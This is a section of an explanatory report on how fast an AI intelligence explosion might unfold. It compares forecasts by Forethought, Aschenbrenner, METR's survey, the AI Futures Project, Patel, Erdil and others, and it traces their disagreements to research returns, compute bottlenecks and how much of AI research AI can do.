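Forethought describes two ways the chip loops could take over. In its "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid explosion and then slows, and chips later drive a second, slower acceleration. In its "gradual" scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress. Progress begins at roughly the pace of 2020–2024, and automated factories speed it up until AI's growth has a doubling time of months or less. On this view, a shortage of compute delays an intelligence explosion but does not prevent it.

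The same scenarios can be reassuring because factories and power plants need land, permits and years of visible work. Governments would have both a warning and a way to intervene, as New Mexico's regulators did with one pipeline. A software explosion could happen inside existing data centres before anyone outside the company noticed. Ord worries that very fast self-improvement would leave society no chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful AI. If progress had to wait for construction, society would keep some of that chance.

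How much time society gains depends on how capable AI is when software progress stalls. If AI has already surpassed the best human researchers, dangerous systems may exist before the first new factory opens. Refusing permits in one country may just move the work elsewhere. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger role in an explosion that relies on factories, because they have strong industry and looser regulation.

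The extra time would also shrink if AI learned to build faster. A new chip factory now takes four to five years to build, and few of the delays come from a lack of ideas. If robots took over construction and cut that to two years, the slow loops would no longer reliably provide that extra time.

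## How fast do forecasters expect takeoff to be, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts published in November 2026 range from superintelligence within about a year to full automation around 2040. *Superintelligence* here means AI that is better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. Most of the real disagreement comes from different guesses about how much faster AI research would go once AI did all of it, and how long it could keep up that pace.

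### A decade of progress in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest forecasts in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024). He thought AI could match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. Companies could then run perhaps 100 million copies, which would probably make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less. At the rate he used, about threefold a year, ten years of progress would make algorithms about 100,000 times more efficient.

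Aschenbrenner considered compute for experiments the most important bottleneck. He didn't expect a million times as much research to speed up progress a millionfold, but he found it hard to believe that it wouldn't speed it up tenfold. In the CES function, with equal weights for labour and compute, a tenfold speedup implies a $\rho$ of about −0.3, close to the −0.4 that sceptics take from manufacturing. So he had already allowed for a severe shortage of compute when he arrived at a decade of progress in a year.

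His forecast holds only if progress stays near that tenfold pace for the whole year, even as ideas get harder to find. He replied that such a huge increase in research would outweigh diminishing returns for a long time. But once the pace nears the limit set by compute, adding researchers can't make up for ideas being harder to find. He also expected the last tasks that AI couldn't do to cause a delay of a couple of years, which put the tenfold acceleration in 2028 and superintelligence before the end of the decade.

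### Forethought's simulations

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates this process many times under different assumptions. Each simulation starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed. Four inputs vary:

| Input | Range | Median |
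|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2–32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, $r$, at the start | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6–16 | 11 |
| Doublings of the pace when the AI workforce doubles, $p$ | 0.15–0.6 | 0.3 |

Davidson and Houlden based the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' estimates of the total gain implied that software would improve about 10 times as fast, but their estimates for separate sources of speed-up implied 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

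Each doubling of software takes $2^{p(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the one before. The simulations represent the limits of software by lowering $r$ by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. The distance to the limit is the least certain input, because it combines guesses about how much more efficiently people learn than AI with guesses about how far AI could surpass people.

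The results are:

| AI progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means the combined gains from better software and more chips in a recent year. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of those gains came from software, so fitting three years of progress into one with no new chips requires software to improve six times as fast as before, on average.

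The initial speed-up nearly determines whether that happens. About 60% of its assumed distribution lies above six, which is close to the simulations' result. That result therefore mostly reflects the guess about how fast research would go at the start.

The returns to research matter much more for the larger gain. The table below starts from the median speed-up of eight and keeps $r$ constant, which the simulations do not (these calculations are not Forethought's):

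| $r$ | Time for 3 years of progress | Time for 10 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17 months | 37 years |
| 1 | 9 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 10 months |

An $r$ of about 0.9 is enough to fit three years of progress into one, even though it is below the threshold for acceleration. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires $r$ to stay well above 1. In four out of ten simulations, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so the ten-year gain is impossible whatever the other inputs are.

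In a separate note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year on fixed hardware. That is five years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. The simulations would put the chance at 20–60%. Davidson's range may be lower because it reflects the shortage of compute, whereas the simulations set the elasticity of substitution at 1, which puts no ceiling on speed.

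### A small survey

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was whether effective compute, which counts both growth in chips and better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

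They then answered again, assuming that AI outperformed human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. But the experts considered the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They apparently thought that AI could succeed at month-long projects while essential work still required people.

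With so few participants, these medians say little about what experts in general believe. On several questions the answers differed by orders of magnitude.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, changed its forecast most visibly. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had described a takeoff during 2027, the year they considered most likely, although their median dates were later.

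In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in chips and staff to delay it further. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with the best human team in the world.

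The group publishes its reasons and openly revises its forecasts, but a forecast that moves by a year or more on a few months of data can easily move back. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

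Cotra's "naive extrapolation" still gives the earliest date, with superintelligence arriving within a year if the acceleration compounds. Steady compounding might not be enough for that, because if the pace of progress doubled every year, it would be only four times its starting level in late 2027.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

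Two weeks later, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Stockfish study. In it, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, sooner than the multi-decade timelines that Epoch AI says he used to argue for.

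### Which forecasts can be compared?

| Forecaster and date | Event | Probability or date | Main bottleneck or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 100,000-fold gain from algorithms in a year or less, after AI takes over AI research | Probable | Compute for experiments |
| Forethought, August 2025 | 3 years of AI progress in one year, after full automation, on fixed chips | About 60% | Initial speed-up, which depends on compute for experiments |
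| Forethought, August 2025 | 10 years of AI progress in one year, on the same terms | About 20% | Diminishing returns and the limits of software |
| Davidson, 2025 | 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, on fixed chips | 10–40% | Compute for experiments |
| METR survey, August 2025 | 6 years' growth in effective compute within two years, before 2029, including new chips | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | No single one |
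| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | A deliberate slowdown |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if acceleration compounds | Within a year | None, by assumption |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Automating AI research |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | About 20% | Fixed compute and real-world data |
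| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% | A deliberate slowdown |

Forethought's 60% and the 20% from METR's survey can be consistent, because Forethought assumes that AI already does all the research and the survey doesn't. Someone who gave full automation a one-in-three chance of arriving in time and accepted Forethought's 60% would also get 20%. The survey's threshold is easier to meet than Forethought's because new chips count, but harder because growth has to average three times the old pace over two years.

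Aschenbrenner's decade of progress is also much smaller than Forethought's. His is a 100,000-fold gain because he counts only algorithms, while Forethought's is a ten-billion-fold gain because it also counts chips. Forethought's 20% is therefore not an estimate of how likely Aschenbrenner is to be right, though Davidson's 10–40% is much closer to one.

The dates aren't directly comparable either, because they refer to different levels of AI capability. Forethought's simulations begin with AI less capable than the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, whereas Patel's date is for AI that at least matches the best experts in every field. Tadepalli's 49% is a share of simulations, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% is for an event that requires cheap robots, so neither can be compared directly with the probabilities in the table.

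Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the same event and deadline, as do the two groups in METR's survey. Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% are closer than their reputations might suggest. Both told Patel that society needs a plan at either probability.

### Does a record of underestimating AI settle it?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

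Todd was more optimistic than most, but expected AI to score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Models reached 94% by September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that experts also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025, the median expert on its panel expected AI to score 33% on a hard test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

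This is a good reason to distrust the low numbers from superforecasters, including the 8% in METR's survey. But these forecasts were mostly about test scores, while takeoff depends on whether AI makes progress accelerate. Todd says his own early misses came mainly from doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would continue. Someone could correct that mistake by extending the trend and still expect no explosion. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the progress of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so we can't tell from short-term accuracy which group is right about the longer term.

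Forecasts of acceleration would be better evidence, but there are few of them. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR estimates a factor of about two for Anthropic. This suggests Greenblatt's forecast was too low, though METR's range of plausible values goes down to 1.3.

Cautious forecasters have also been right about some things. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts he scored, but he found that events had moved at only 70–90% of the pace it predicted. However, it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning \$38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about \$65 billion.

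### Where the disagreement comes from

Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how confident to be in a software explosion. It would require AI to make far better use of a fixed pool of chips and real-world data, and to keep improving over many orders of magnitude. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that.

The dispute is partly about $r$, and both sides start from the same data. Erdil co-wrote the study that supplied Forethought's starting figure of 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted it five times:

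| Adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training count too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The adjustments almost cancel, but each is large enough to change the conclusion. The first doubles $r$, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other adjustments give an $r$ of 0.6. If $r$ stayed constant and research started at eight times the old pace, three years of progress would take more than five years instead of about six months. A sceptic can therefore accept Erdil's data but expect no explosion because they reject this adjustment.

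How well thinking can replace compute matters just as much. Forethought's economic model represents this with $\rho$, where lower values mean thinking is a poorer substitute. The model gives an initial speed-up of 15 when $\rho$ is 0. With the same workforce and equal weights, the speed-up falls to 7.5 when $\rho$ is −0.2, 4.3 at −0.4 and 2 at −1. Software has to improve six times as fast to fit three years of progress into one, so the initial speed-up is large enough at −0.2 but not at −0.4. Experiments that need less compute could raise the speed later, but only if small tests are enough.

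Forecasters also disagree about how much of the research AI can do. Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has advanced fastest. AI still shows little sign of inventing new fields or asking deep questions, but it solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. AI companies care mostly about whether a method works, so trying thousands of plausible combinations of known methods may help them more than it helps mathematicians. Patel cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas. If so, the finding that AI models mostly combine known methods is weaker evidence against their ability to do AI research than it seems.

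One weakness of the comparison is that checking a proof takes little compute, while testing whether a new training method works in a large model can take thousands of chips. AI could therefore become superhuman at proposing methods and still be held up by slow experiments. People may also keep doing some of the research. If they still did a fifth of it at their old pace, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to fivefold.

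Forecasters disagree most about the lessons of economic history when they predict AI's effects outside AI research. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) contrasts predictions of a rapid transformation with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with Erdil and the economist Tamay Besiroglu, uses the Industrial Revolution as its model. More horsepower was only one part of that revolution, along with changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the growth of cities.

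That history is a good reason to expect a delay between better AI and a transformed economy. It is much weaker evidence against a software explosion, because a company can retrain a model in its own data centre without waiting for changes in law or farming. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Cotra suggests asking them how many years of ordinary progress in batteries, materials, robots and similar technology would happen each year if AI did all the intellectual work.

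METR's survey asked a cruder version of that question: whether world energy use would double or halve within a year. It also asked about the risk of COVID-scale disasters. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every such event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap did not close even when both groups assumed that AI progress had become ten times faster.
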